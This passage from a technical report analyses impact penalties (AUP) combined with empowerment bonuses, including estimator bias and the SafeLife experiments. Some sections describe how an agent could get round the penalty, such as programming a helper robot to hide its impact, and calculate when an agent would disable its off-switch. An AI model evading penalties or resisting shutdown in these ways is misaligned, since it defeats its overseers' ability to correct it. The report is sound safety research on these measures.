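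Using the agent's own reward, including the bonus, closes this gap but not Armstrong's. He showed Turner a version in which the agent programs the second robot to compensate for timing. If the agent finishes the robot on schedule, the robot holds the agent back for one turn before starting work. If the agent pauses, the robot starts at once. Building and pausing then have the same expected value at every step, so the penalty never applies. Turner broadly accepted the point but expected a better design to fix the problem, because earlier objections to AUP had been fixable. Armstrong replied that every earlier impact measure had also proved breakable. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner was less hopeful about using such penalties on very advanced systems. Even if the penalty worked, he expected competition between developers to push its weight down until someone set it too low.

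Another objection is that an agent can do great harm without gaining anything. Krakovna gave the example of an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. A pandemic does not help it design more viruses, so a penalty on gains in its ability to achieve its own goal would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic. Earlier in the exchange, Turner had said he aimed the formula at very capable agents that seek power, and agreed that it was unsuited to other problems, such as avoiding side effects in *SafeLife*.

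Adding the bonus doesn't answer the objection, because the bonus discourages losses of the agent's own options, and the laboratory may work as well as before. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan raised the same worry about a broken vase, which matters because a person can no longer use it, not because a robot can't. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are easier to specify. He added that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. A gains-only penalty protects people's ability to correct the robot, but the bonus has to protect the robot's ability to do the right thing.

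The bonus also weakens the protection against resisting correction, because an agent that stays on keeps collecting it. Under Turner's formula with the bonus included, disabling the off-switch at the last possible moment incurs a penalty of 1.004λ and preserves a bonus of 249β per bit of empowerment. At β = 1/500, the agent disables the switch for λ up to about 0.5 if it has 1 bit, and up to about 2 if it has 4 bits, compared with 0.125 in Turner's test (calculated for this report). The protection is still far stronger than under the one-step penalty with random functions, where the delay reduces the penalty for disabling the switch to almost zero.

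### Options lost for free and regained at a price

A penalty on gains also penalizes recoveries. Suppose an agent can reach sixteen rooms, then drops its key down a drain and can reach only two. The loss incurs no penalty. If the agent then has one chance to fish the key out, the stepwise baseline compares the sixteen rooms it would regain with the two it would have after doing nothing. The penalty is 0.41λ, the same as for a key the agent had never owned, so any λ that deters it from taking a new key also deters it from recovering the old one.

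AUP applies this penalty too, but it also penalizes the original loss, so the agent has more reason to be careful with the key. Without the penalty on losses, only the bonus encourages care, and it cannot prevent accidents.

After smaller losses, the agent is less willing to recover when it has fewer options left. With random auxiliary functions and λ = 2,000β, an agent that falls from sixteen rooms to eight takes a one-time chance to recover, because the break-even ratio for that step is about 4,200. It also recovers from four rooms to eight, where the ratio is about 2,240. If it falls from four rooms to two, it stays there, because the ratio is only 1,245 (calculated for this report).

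If the opportunity to recover stays open, the penalty with random functions is tiny and the agent takes the opportunity. Turner's formula with the bonus included penalizes a lasting opportunity as much as a brief one. At λ = 1,000β, the agent would not pick up a key within reach that added three bits of empowerment.

The same asymmetry affects the task. Suppose the shortest path to the goal leads through a vase, and avoiding it takes a step aside and a later step back. Under Turner's formula, the step aside moves the agent further from the goal and incurs no penalty, but the extra step back adds a penalty of λ. The careful route is therefore penalized more than the direct one, and nothing discourages the agent from breaking the vase unless doing so lowers its own prospects (worked here).

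Preventing a loss also counts as a gain. If the front door is open and the wind could break a vase inside, a gains-only penalty penalizes the agent for closing the door but not for having opened it, even with a long lookahead. When Filan raised the door example, Turner said that the stepwise baseline was meant to let people respond to what the agent had done, and that the baseline cannot distinguish their response from the wind.

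They discussed changing the default policy that the agent compares its actions with. If the default were to maintain the agent's power instead of doing nothing, recovering a dropped key or closing the door would match the default and incur no penalty. But Turner pointed out that such a default would take the sushi off the conveyor belt to keep it available, so the agent would have an incentive to interfere with other people's food. He thought a default that maximizes power might work in a small gridworld but not in the real world, where it would mean accumulating resources without a penalty.

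## How accurately can the empowerment bonus be estimated?

The calculations so far used each state's exact empowerment in bits, which is easy to count with sixteen rooms. In a larger world, the agent has to estimate its empowerment from experience, and the bonus is then β times the estimate. For the key offered only once, with the scaled penalty and γ = 0.996, each bit of error in the estimated gain shifts the break-even ratio by about 605, a third of its correct value (calculated for this report).

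The standard exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a distribution over action sequences, works out which future states would result, shifts weight towards the sequences with the most distinctive outcomes, and repeats this until the mutual information stops rising. It has to go through every sequence, and an agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps but about 95 trillion of twenty. The number of states also grows rapidly if the world contains objects the agent can move.

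### Guessing the skill from the outcome

Most current estimators use a classifier to infer which skill the agent used from where it ended up. Each skill is a policy with a label z. The agent picks one at random with probability p(z), carries it out, and ends up in some future state s⁺. The classifier, usually a neural network, takes the agent's starting state and s⁺ as input and gives each skill a probability q(z | s⁺) of having been used. Its score for the skill that was used is log₂[q(z | s⁺)/p(z)], which is positive when the classifier gives that skill a higher probability than p(z).

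Let p(z | s⁺) be the true probability that skill z produced s⁺. The mutual information between skill and future state then splits into two parts:

I(Z; S⁺) = average of log₂[p(z | s⁺)/p(z)]

= average of log₂[q(z | s⁺)/p(z)] + average of log₂[p(z | s⁺)/q(z | s⁺)].

The first part is the classifier's average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. Because the divergence is never negative, the average score cannot exceed the mutual information. It equals the mutual information only if the classifier's probabilities match the true ones, as Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) note in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*. In H, with one skill for each of the sixteen rooms, a perfect classifier scores 4 bits. One that gives the right skill a probability of 0.8 scores log₂(0.8 × 16), or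 3.68 bits.

Mohamed and Rezende applied this bound to empowerment in 2015, using a classifier that predicted the action sequence. They tested it in worlds of at most 400 states, where they could also run the exact algorithm. In a world of two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90, which suggests that they ranked the squares almost perfectly but were slightly off in scale or level. An agent that only seeks empowerment needs only the ranking, but in a combined reward the scale matters too, because increasing every estimate by 10 per cent has the same effect as raising β by 10 per cent.

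### Two gaps below the true value

The classifier's score falls short of potential empowerment for two separate reasons:

estimated empowerment ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment.

The first gap arises when the classifier fails to tell apart skills that lead to different places. The second arises when the skills don't reach every place available from the state. If the agent in H has learned to reach only eight of the sixteen rooms, its effective empowerment is 3 bits, and no classifier can raise the estimate above that.

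The gaps affect the balance only to the extent that they differ between states. A classifier that gives the right skill a probability of 0.8 in both L and H underestimates empowerment by 0.32 bits in each, so the estimated gain is still 3 bits. If the classifier is perfect with the two rooms of L but reaches only 0.8 with the sixteen rooms of H, the break-even ratio drops from 1,814 to about 1,620. If it is perfect everywhere but the agent can reach only eight rooms from H, the ratio is about 1,210 (calculated for this report). An error that is the same in every state still matters when the agent could finish its task, because the agent would give up the whole estimated bonus by finishing, not just the difference between two states.

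The skill gap can be very large. Song and colleagues tested language-model agents in a 4 × 4 gridworld with six movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When they removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, even though the environments themselves had not changed.

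The bonus for an unchanged state therefore rises as the agent's skills improve. In an appendix to *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues prove that effective empowerment never falls during training if the classifier is always perfect and every policy update is a true improvement, but they add that neither condition holds with neural networks. The AUP penalty should not rise with skill, because its Q-values assume optimal behaviour. At λ/β = 1,500, an agent that can reach eight rooms from H does not take the key, but it does once it has learned to reach all sixteen. A later section covers how this drift affects training.

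### Estimates that are too low or too noisy

A classifier over a large or continuous range of skills is hard to normalize so that its probabilities add up to 1. Many estimators therefore use a critic, a network that only scores how well a skill and a future state fit together. These estimators differ in how they turn the scores into bits, and the choice is largely a trade-off between bias and variance.

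InfoNCE takes *n* pairs of skills and outcomes, and for each outcome the critic tries to pick the right skill out of the *n*. The estimate is log₂ *n* plus the average base-2 logarithm of the probability the critic gives the right skill. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ *n*, which is 8 bits for 256 samples. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that InfoNCE is a true lower bound, and noted that it needs large batches when the mutual information is high.

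The table shows the average estimate from 256 samples for an agent that can reach each room with certainty. We calculated these averages for this report, assuming an ideal critic.

| Rooms | Empowerment | InfoNCE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.00 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 3.96 bits |
| 256 | 8 bits | 7.18 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 7.76 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 8.00 bits |

For the key in L, the error is negligible, and the break-even ratio falls only from 1,814 to about 1,790. For a one-time key that takes an agent from 1,024 rooms to a million, the estimated gain is 0.24 bits instead of 10, and the ratio falls from about 2.6 million to 60,000. The lower ratio partly corrects for AUP being weakest against agents that already have many options. But the ceiling on the estimate depends on the batch size, which designers usually choose to suit their hardware. The ceiling also makes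 the bonus less effective at protecting against losses, since an agent that gave up access to all but 1,024 of its million rooms would lose only 0.24 bits of estimated empowerment.

MINE, another common estimator, has no such ceiling. It averages the critic's score T over real pairs of skills and outcomes, then subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^T over pairs formed at random. With 1,024 rooms, a random skill and a random room match once in 1,024 times. An ideal critic makes e^T equal to 1,024 for a match and 0 for any other pair, so the long-run average is 1. But 78 per cent of batches of 256 random pairs contain no match (calculated here). The average is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the estimate is infinite. A trained network gives non-matching pairs small positive values, so in practice the estimate is finite but far too high.

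Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, worked out how bad the noise must be. For an ideal critic, e^T is the ratio r between the probability of a pair among real pairs and its probability among mismatched ones. The variance of r over mismatched pairs equals its average over real pairs minus 1. That average is at least e^I, where I is the mutual information in nats, because the average of a quantity is never below the exponential of its average logarithm. Averaging over *n* samples divides the variance by *n*, so for large *n*

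variance of the MINE estimate ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

With 256 samples, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.24 nats (0.35 bits) at 4 bits of empowerment, and 2 nats (2.9 bits) at 10 bits. The second figure is rough, because 256 is not a large sample when matches occur once in 1,024. The designer has to double the batch for every extra bit of empowerment to keep the noise constant. Poole and colleagues add that MINE's sample estimates are neither an upper nor a lower bound, so they can be too high or too low.

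If a designer measured the gain from the key with one batch in L and one in H, noise at this minimum would give the break-even ratio a standard deviation of about 220. Fresh noise at every step would mostly average out over the hundreds of steps the agent spends in H. But if a network learns the bonus from noisy estimates, some of its errors stay attached to particular states, and the agent will seek out the states whose bonus is most overestimated. Among 100 states that all have 4 bits of empowerment, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.35 bits, the highest estimate is on average about 0.9 bits too high. Staying in that state earns the agent over 200β more reward than the true bonus would give (calculated for this report). If the agent can move between these states freely, AUP hardly penalizes it for going there.

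Song and Ermon also proposed limiting how much any one mismatched pair can contribute to the average. In one benchmark, this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with an estimator related to MINE that had similar bias. They then used images to test whether the estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, and none passed every test. For example, two independent images should carry twice the information of one, but when the information was high, the critic-based estimators gave about the same value for two as for one. If an empowerment estimator failed this way, an agent that gained a second, separate set of sixteen options would get no extra bonus, although its empowerment had risen from 4 bits to 8.

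More recent tests confirm that these estimators do poorly when mutual information is high. In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026) simulated noisy channels whose true mutual information they could calculate. InfoNCE, MINE and the limited version all fell well below it. Their own method learns how likely each output is for a given input, then averages over the known distribution of inputs to find how likely the output is overall. This gives a lower bound, which came very close to the true value with about 1,000 training examples. Another method, which trained a second network to estimate the overall probability, overestimated the information. The new method could suit empowerment, because an agent that picks its own skills knows their distribution. It can also search for the inputs that transmit the most information, which is the step from effective to potential empowerment. The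 result is then a lower bound only after a fresh experiment with those inputs. The paper tests the method on simulated signals and recordings from salamander nerve cells, but not on agents.

### Estimating empowerment while acting

Two papers from October 2026 apply such estimates to simulated robots and games. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use two policies. The first seeks empowerment and acts for the first 100 steps of each episode. The second then draws a random skill and carries it out for 300 steps, or up to 900 in Crafter. A classifier predicts the skill from the state at the handover and a state some random number of steps later. The second policy learns to make its skills easy to predict. The first policy's reward is the second's expected score, averaged over eight random skills.

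In Crafter, the agents trained for at least a billion steps with no reward for any of the game's 22 achievements, and they reached seven or eight per episode. The best earlier result for exploration without a task reward was about 5.5. The agents collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, they also learned to wall themselves in with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night.

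The classifier in Crafter saw only the twelve features that describe the agent's inventory, so empowerment here meant control over what the agent was carrying. The researchers left out health and hunger to avoid encouraging skills such as deliberately losing health. Although earlier theoretical work had predicted that empowered agents would gather resources, which AUP is supposed to discourage, the gathering in Crafter is partly a result of this choice of features. House building reflects that choice less directly, but the paper documents it with selected episodes and does not report how often it happened.

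The AntSoccer experiments show the effect of this choice more clearly. When all 42 features of the state counted, the four-legged robot settled in the middle of its arena. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball instead and used its skills to kick and dribble the ball in different directions. The gripper settled behind the blocks in BuilderBench, where only the positions of the three blocks counted. Two older methods, including Mohamed and Rezende's, did not reliably find these positions for the robot and gripper. Neither method had complete published code, so Ji and her co-authors had to write much of it themselves, which may have put the older methods at a disadvantage.

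In these experiments, a more flexible classifier usually gave worse results, although it should narrow the gap between estimated and effective empowerment. With all 42 features as input, it gave higher estimates while the robot explored less and ended up further from the centre. When its input was only the ball's position, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for the restricted classifier, and the skills barely moved the ball. Estimates can be high without useful skills for two reasons. First, the estimate is a lower bound on mutual information only on average over fresh data, so a classifier that has memorized its training data can overestimate the mutual information on that data. Second, the mutual information itself can be high for skills that barely differ, as with the robot arm that can stop at 1,024 positions within a millimetre. In both cases,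 the bonus grows without a matching rise in the penalty.

The researchers countered this by adding random noise to the states the classifier sees during training, so it has to rely on differences larger than the noise. They also restricted the classifier's form so that it judges a skill only by the direction in which a learned summary of the state has moved.

The normalizing term that makes the full score a lower bound on mutual information also discourages exploration. In Crafter, agents trained without the term reached more than nine achievements, the best result in the paper, but their values no longer estimated empowerment. Agents trained with it throughout reached far fewer. The main method leaves the term out for the first 30 per cent of training and phases it in between then and the 80 per cent mark. For most of training, the reward is therefore not in bits of empowerment, and a break-even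 ratio calculated in bits does not apply to it.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

Garg and colleagues estimate empowerment from a fixed set of recorded steps, without letting the agent act. Each step consists of a state, an action and the next state, with no label to show what the agent was trying to do. For each of 50 skills, a network learns the occupancy, which is the probability of finding the agent in a given state s⁺ at a random future time. The network can learn this one step at a time, as with Q-values, because the probability of being in s⁺ is γ times the same probability from the next state, plus 1 − γ if the agent is already in s⁺. The method then adjusts the skills to make their occupancies easier to tell apart, while keeping their actions close to the recorded ones.

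In a continuous world without randomness, this measure too can be high for skills that barely differ. It equals γ log K for any K skills whose paths never share a state after the start. With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, that is 5.59 bits in both an open field and a narrow corridor. The bonus would be constant, and any positive λ would deter the agent from taking the key. Garg and his co-authors therefore add a little noise to every action, so that nearby paths overlap. In their experiments, the estimates stayed about the same as the amount of noise varied over a thousandfold range, possibly because the network already represents each skill's future as a blurred region of states.

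The researchers could not calculate true empowerment in these environments, so they judged their maps of estimated empowerment by eye. The maps look sensible, with estimates that peak around the ball in the soccer arena and at the corridor junctions of a maze, and are lower in dead ends. During a recorded episode, estimated empowerment rises as the robot approaches the ball and drops sharply at the kick.

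None of the four older estimators that the paper adapted to recorded data produced a comparable map. One used 15 skills and gave its maximum value, log₂ 15 or 3.9 bits, almost everywhere. Another, based on the same formula as MINE, gave values that the paper calls "virtually unbounded". A third used an InfoNCE bound with eight samples, so it could not exceed 3 bits. At that sample size, even an ideal critic would lower the break-even ratio for the one-time key to about 1,020 (calculated here). The fourth captured the broad pattern but was noisy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimation method, because three of the four measured the influence of a single recorded action rather than of a skill.

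The new estimator can also fail badly. In one soccer dataset, almost every recording near the ball showed the robot dribbling. When the researchers constrained the method ten times more strongly to the recorded actions, all the skills near the ball turned into dribbling and the classifier could not tell them apart. The estimated empowerment was therefore low near the ball, where it should have been highest. An agent with this bonus would have an incentive to stay away from the ball, even though it would have more options there.

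Even good estimates may need a new weight for each dataset. Garg and his co-authors tried bonus weights of 3, 10 and 30 when they used their estimates to guide exploration. For the same cube-moving task, 10 worked best with one set of recordings and 30 with another, noisier set. In a combined reward, raising β from 10 to 30 without changing λ would reduce λ/β to a third of its previous value.

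## How do errors in auxiliary values distort the penalty?

The agent also has to estimate its auxiliary Q-values. The penalty depends only on differences between them, which can be far smaller than the values themselves. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, a Q-value can be as high as 250, but a move that the agent can undo in one step changes it by at most 1. In L, if the offer of the key lapses, waiting has an average Q-value of 165. A 1 per cent error in that value is about 1.7, which is more than the most such a move can change it (calculated for this report).

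Ordinary Q-learners have the same difficulty. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that in the video game *Seaquest* the best action's Q-value was on average only about 0.04 above the second best's, while state values were about 15. Small errors could therefore change which action looked best. An ordinary learner loses little by confusing two almost equally good actions, but an AUP agent loses more because the absolute value in the penalty makes errors of either sign reduce its reward.

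### Why errors favour doing nothing

Suppose an action has no effect on an auxiliary value, and the agent's estimates for the action and the no-op have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation t. The difference between the estimates then has mean zero and standard deviation √2 × t. The absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

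average penalty = √(2/π) × √2 × t = 2t/√π ≈ 1.13t.

A gains-only penalty ignores the half of these errors that look like losses, so it averages 0.56t. The no-op never incurs either kind of penalty, because the agent subtracts the no-op's estimate from itself. Errors therefore make every other action look worse than doing nothing, even if each estimate is right on average.

The distortion fades as the true change grows. The table gives average penalties in units of t, all calculated for this report.

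| Size of the true change | AUP | Gains only, true gain | Gains only, true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Taking the key that is offered only once changes Q-values by 68 on average, so errors of 1 or 2 hardly affect its penalty and mostly affect the penalties for harmless actions. With the scale term, and errors of 1 per cent of a typical auxiliary value, a harmless action incurs an average penalty of 0.011λ. Thirty-seven such actions together incur a larger penalty than taking the one-time key, and with errors of 10 per cent, four such actions are enough to exceed it (calculated for this report).

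For the key that stays available, errors of 1 per cent raise the average penalty from 0.0035λ to about 0.012λ and lower the break-even ratio from 214,000 to about 64,000. But the penalty for a harmless step is now nearly as large as the penalty for the key, so a large λ also stops the agent from walking, and the lower ratio is not a real improvement.

The bonus worsens this distortion, because an agent that takes a key and waits in H is penalized once and then keeps collecting the bonus. An agent that works on a task incurs a penalty from estimation errors at almost every step. These errors therefore discourage work more than they discourage acquiring options and leaving them unused.

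Once training of the auxiliary networks stops, their errors are fixed, and the agent can learn to favour actions whose errors cancel. It cannot avoid an error in the no-op's value this way. If that estimate is 5 too high in some state, every other action there appears to lose about 5.

### Averaging over more auxiliary functions

Turner describes the AUP penalty as a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over randomly drawn auxiliary functions to approximate the average over all of them. Drawing more functions brings the penalty closer to its true average when the Q-values are exact, but noisy Q-values add a bias that drawing more functions doesn't reduce. For a harmless action and *n* functions with independent errors, the penalty has a mean of 1.13t whatever *n* is, and a standard deviation of 0.85t/√n. Some harmless actions therefore receive almost no penalty by chance when there is one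 function, but almost all receive a penalty of about 1.13t when there are thirty (worked here).

The designer could instead average the differences over the functions before taking the absolute value. Errors of opposite sign then cancel, and the bias falls to 1.13t/√n, or 0.21t for thirty functions. But real changes of opposite sign cancel too, so the penalty for permanently swapping two rooms for two others almost disappears.

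A better fix is to train several networks for each auxiliary function, average their estimates for that function, take the absolute value, and only then average over functions. Using four networks per function halves the bias without letting real changes cancel out across functions (worked here). However, it takes four times as much training and doesn't remove errors that all four networks share.

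### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning also makes errors that are not zero on average. It updates each estimate using the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite an earlier result for *m* actions whose errors are uniform between −ε and ε. The next update is then too high by up to

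γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

For the five actions in the AUP gridworlds, this bias is about 0.66ε. If every update had the same bias, it would build up to 166ε at γ = 0.996 (calculated here).

Overestimates can arise even without random events. Van Hasselt et al. fitted smooth curves to exact values at a few points, using a different set of points for each of ten equally good actions. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. They also found that the value estimates of a deep Q-network (DQN) were consistently higher than the returns it achieved in six Atari games. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

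Overvaluing the states after the action and after the no-op by the same amount, say 50, does not change the penalty, because the errors cancel in the difference. Overestimation distorts the penalty when one state offers more similar options than the other. Suppose an auxiliary function gives the same reward in all sixteen rooms, so that taking the key should incur no penalty under it. If each room's estimated value has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation t, the highest of sixteen estimates is on average 1.77t too high, but the highest of two is only 0.56t too high. The key therefore appears to raise attainable utility by 1.2t (worked here), and the penalty counts options that have no use, somewhat as empowerment does. Averaging across auxiliary functions before taking the absolute value does not remove this error, because it has the same sign for every such function.

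The usual remedy for overestimation, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. One picks the best action and the other supplies its value, so an error that makes an action look best doesn't also inflate its value. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes that this replaces overestimation with underestimation, which can also be large.

The absolute value is a maximum, since |x| is the larger of x and −x, so the same remedy can apply to the penalty. The designer uses one pair of estimates to determine whether the action looks like a gain or a loss, and an independent pair to measure the change in that direction. A harmless action then has a penalty of zero on average. But small real changes are now penalized too little, and some harmless actions get a negative penalty, which rewards the agent for taking them. If the designer replaces negative penalties with zero,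 half the original bias returns (worked here).

Too little training can instead leave estimates too low. Suppose the estimate for a room with a constant reward starts at zero, and the learning rate is 1, as in Turner and colleagues' work, so each update replaces the old estimate completely. At γ = 0.9 the estimate comes within 1 per cent of the true value after 44 updates, but at γ = 0.996 it takes about 1,150 (calculated here). An action that leads to a less familiar part of the world can therefore look like a loss under every auxiliary function. AUP would penalize this apparent loss, but a gains-only penalty would not.

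### The SafeLife experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested AUP in *SafeLife* with neural networks, whose estimation error is hard to avoid. *SafeLife* is a large grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent sees a 25 × 25 window of cells and can move in four directions, create or destroy an adjacent cell, or do nothing. Cells right beside the agent neither appear nor die, so it can disturb a changing pattern just by approaching.

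In three of the four tasks, the agent earns rewards for keeping grey cells in marked areas. The easiest, append-still-easy, has few green cells. Append-still has more, and append-spawn adds devices that create yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, prune-still-easy, the agent earns rewards for removing red cells. Green cells never affect the reward, but the side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

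Uniformly random rewards for every state would have been far too hard to learn in worlds with billions of states. The researchers trained the AUP agent in stages instead:

- For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random. The images it collects train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward.
- For the next million steps, it learns Q-values for that reward.
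- For the last 3.9 million steps, it learns the task with the penalty. The auxiliary Q-values stay fixed, and λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The comparison agents trained for the same 5 million steps, with an extra million for every agent in append-still. Most of them, including the AUP agent, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts the policy directly. The researchers also adapted PPO to learn the auxiliary Q-values. These therefore describe the value of a learned policy, which is generally below the best attainable, and don't come from Q-learning's maximum over noisy estimates. The discount factor was 0.97, so Q-values reach at most about 33 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This makes the mismatch of scales milder than in the gridworlds.

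The table compares the AUP agent with a PPO agent that had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | higher | 28% of PPO's |
| append-still | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| prune-still-easy | similar | about 75% |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from its initial state, earned less reward than AUP agents in all four tasks. They caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in append-still and prune-still-easy, where little changes unless the agent intervenes. In append-spawn, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The researchers also replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the image. This did little in prune-still-easy, but in append-spawn the agent matched AUP's reward and caused 48 per cent fewer side effects than PPO.

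These are good results for a penalty based on one arbitrary goal, but the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, usually eight at a time. According to the appendix, AUP's performance also seemed sensitive to which levels the program generated. AUP learned faster than PPO once its task training began. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have acted as a form of shaping, though they had no explanation for how a random goal could give useful guidance.

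### More functions and larger weights

The researchers then varied their settings in append-still-easy. The default settings are one auxiliary function and a final λ of 0.1. Each figure below averages fifteen runs.

| Agent | Reward per episode | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| AUP, default | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| AUP, 2 functions | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| AUP, 4 functions | 9.6 | 3.77 |
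| AUP, 8 functions | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| AUP, final λ = 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| AUP, final λ = 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| AUP, final λ = 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* attributes the results at larger weights to timing. A slow rise in λ lets the agent learn the task first and then look for ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If λ gets too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Estimation errors would produce the same pattern, since the penalty for a harmless action is then 1.13tλ. But exact Q-values would produce it too, because a real penalty on movement also grows with λ, so this part of the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

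The collapse with four and eight auxiliary functions surprised the researchers, because in the earlier gridworlds more functions had reduced side effects without hurting the task. They were also surprised that a single function worked well, and hypothesized that this was because destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for many goals at once. They could not explain the collapse, and called for research into what the auxiliary Q-values represent.

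Bias from estimation errors is a possible cause, but they did not test it. In this part of the experiment, the encoder still produced a single number. The main text describes the auxiliary reward as that number, and the appendix as a random positive multiple of it. Either way, the extra functions added no new goals, but they did add separately trained networks, each with its own errors. Since the formula averages the penalties, exact Q-values should have given about the same penalty for eight functions as for one.

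The average bias should not have risen either, but actions with a small penalty should have become rare. With one function, errors give 28 per cent of harmless actions a penalty below half of t. With two, four and eight functions, the share falls to 15 per cent, 5 per cent and under 1 per cent (calculated for this report, assuming independent errors of equal size). An agent that had relied on actions whose penalty happened to be small would find fewer of them.

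The side-effect scores also suggest estimation errors. Increasing the weight of an accurate penalty should reduce both reward and side effects, as happened when λ rose to 0.5. With four functions, reward fell even further, but the side-effect score rose from 2.19 to 3.77, close to the score with no penalty. With eight, the agent earned almost nothing yet caused more side effects than the agent with λ = 1. A penalty made up largely of errors would have this effect, because it discourages action without steering the agent away from green cells. This evidence is indirect, and a fault in training the extra networks could produce the same numbers. Training two networks on the same auxiliary reward and comparing their estimates would measure t directly.

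Two other results fit the same account. When the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels instead of eight, AUP's side-effect score rose from 2.19 to 3.93 and its reward fell from 30.9 to 26.1. In this case the researchers did suspect that one number might be too little to describe so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also tested encoders with up to 64 outputs, and side effects usually increased. Auxiliary rewards with more dimensions were harder to learn, presumably leaving poorer Q-values. A reviewer objected that this made it impossible to separate the effect of extra dimensions from that of approximation error.

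No one seems to have independently replicated these results. udeepam published code, *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, that applies the method to Procgen, a set of randomly generated video games, but reported no results. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used *SafeLife*, but with a different method that trains a separate safety agent on the environment's own measure of side effects. This avoids errors in auxiliary Q-values but requires knowing which side effects count.

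### Learning the difference directly

The *SafeLife* paper suggests that an agent could learn the auxiliary advantage over inaction, Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op), instead of learning two large values, but leaves this for future work.

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues can remove some of the error from the penalty. One branch estimates a single number for the state, another estimates an adjustment for each action, and their sum is the Q-value. In a test with known Q-values, this worked better than an ordinary network when the researchers added redundant no-ops to raise the number of actions from five to ten or twenty. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) shows that the state's number is the mean Q-value over all actions, so the adjustments are relative to that mean rather than to doing nothing. An AUP agent can still subtract the no-op's adjustment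 from the action's, which removes the state's number, and any error in it, from the penalty. Errors in the adjustments remain, and training still fits the network to the full Q-values.

Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, estimate the difference between two actions' Q-values directly from recorded data, because the difference can be much simpler than either Q-value. Suppose an auxiliary reward depends partly on the weather, which the agent can't influence. Estimating either Q-value then requires a weather forecast, but the forecast is the same for both actions, so it cancels out of the difference.

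The method first predicts the return from the state alone and estimates how likely each action was in the recordings. It then fits the difference to what these predictions leave unexplained. Under its assumptions, the error in the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for *n* recorded episodes, even if the prediction errors shrink only about as fast as 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 episodes, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1.

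The later steps are harder because the action and the no-op lead to different states, whose values the agent must compare. One version of the method uses ordinary Q-value estimates for those steps, and stays accurate if the errors in those estimates are nearly the same after the action as after the no-op. Another version replaces the estimates with a chain of further differences, which avoids that condition but makes the result more variable. Both versions cover a fixed number of steps. For AUP, the agent would also need a good policy for each auxiliary function, since attainable utility assumes the best behaviour after the first action.

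Even estimating the difference directly leaves some bias once the agent takes the absolute value. If the estimate's error is Gaussian with standard deviation u, a harmless action incurs an average penalty of 0.80u. The direct method therefore helps if u is less than about 1.4t, the error from subtracting two separate estimates whose errors each have standard deviation t (calculated here).

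## Can the balance be held while both estimates are being learned?

During training, errors in the bonus and the penalty affect each other, because the agent learns both estimates from the states it visits, and the two terms largely determine which states it visits. No published experiment seems to have trained one agent on both an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty, so the evidence has to come from agents trained with one of the two, or something similar.

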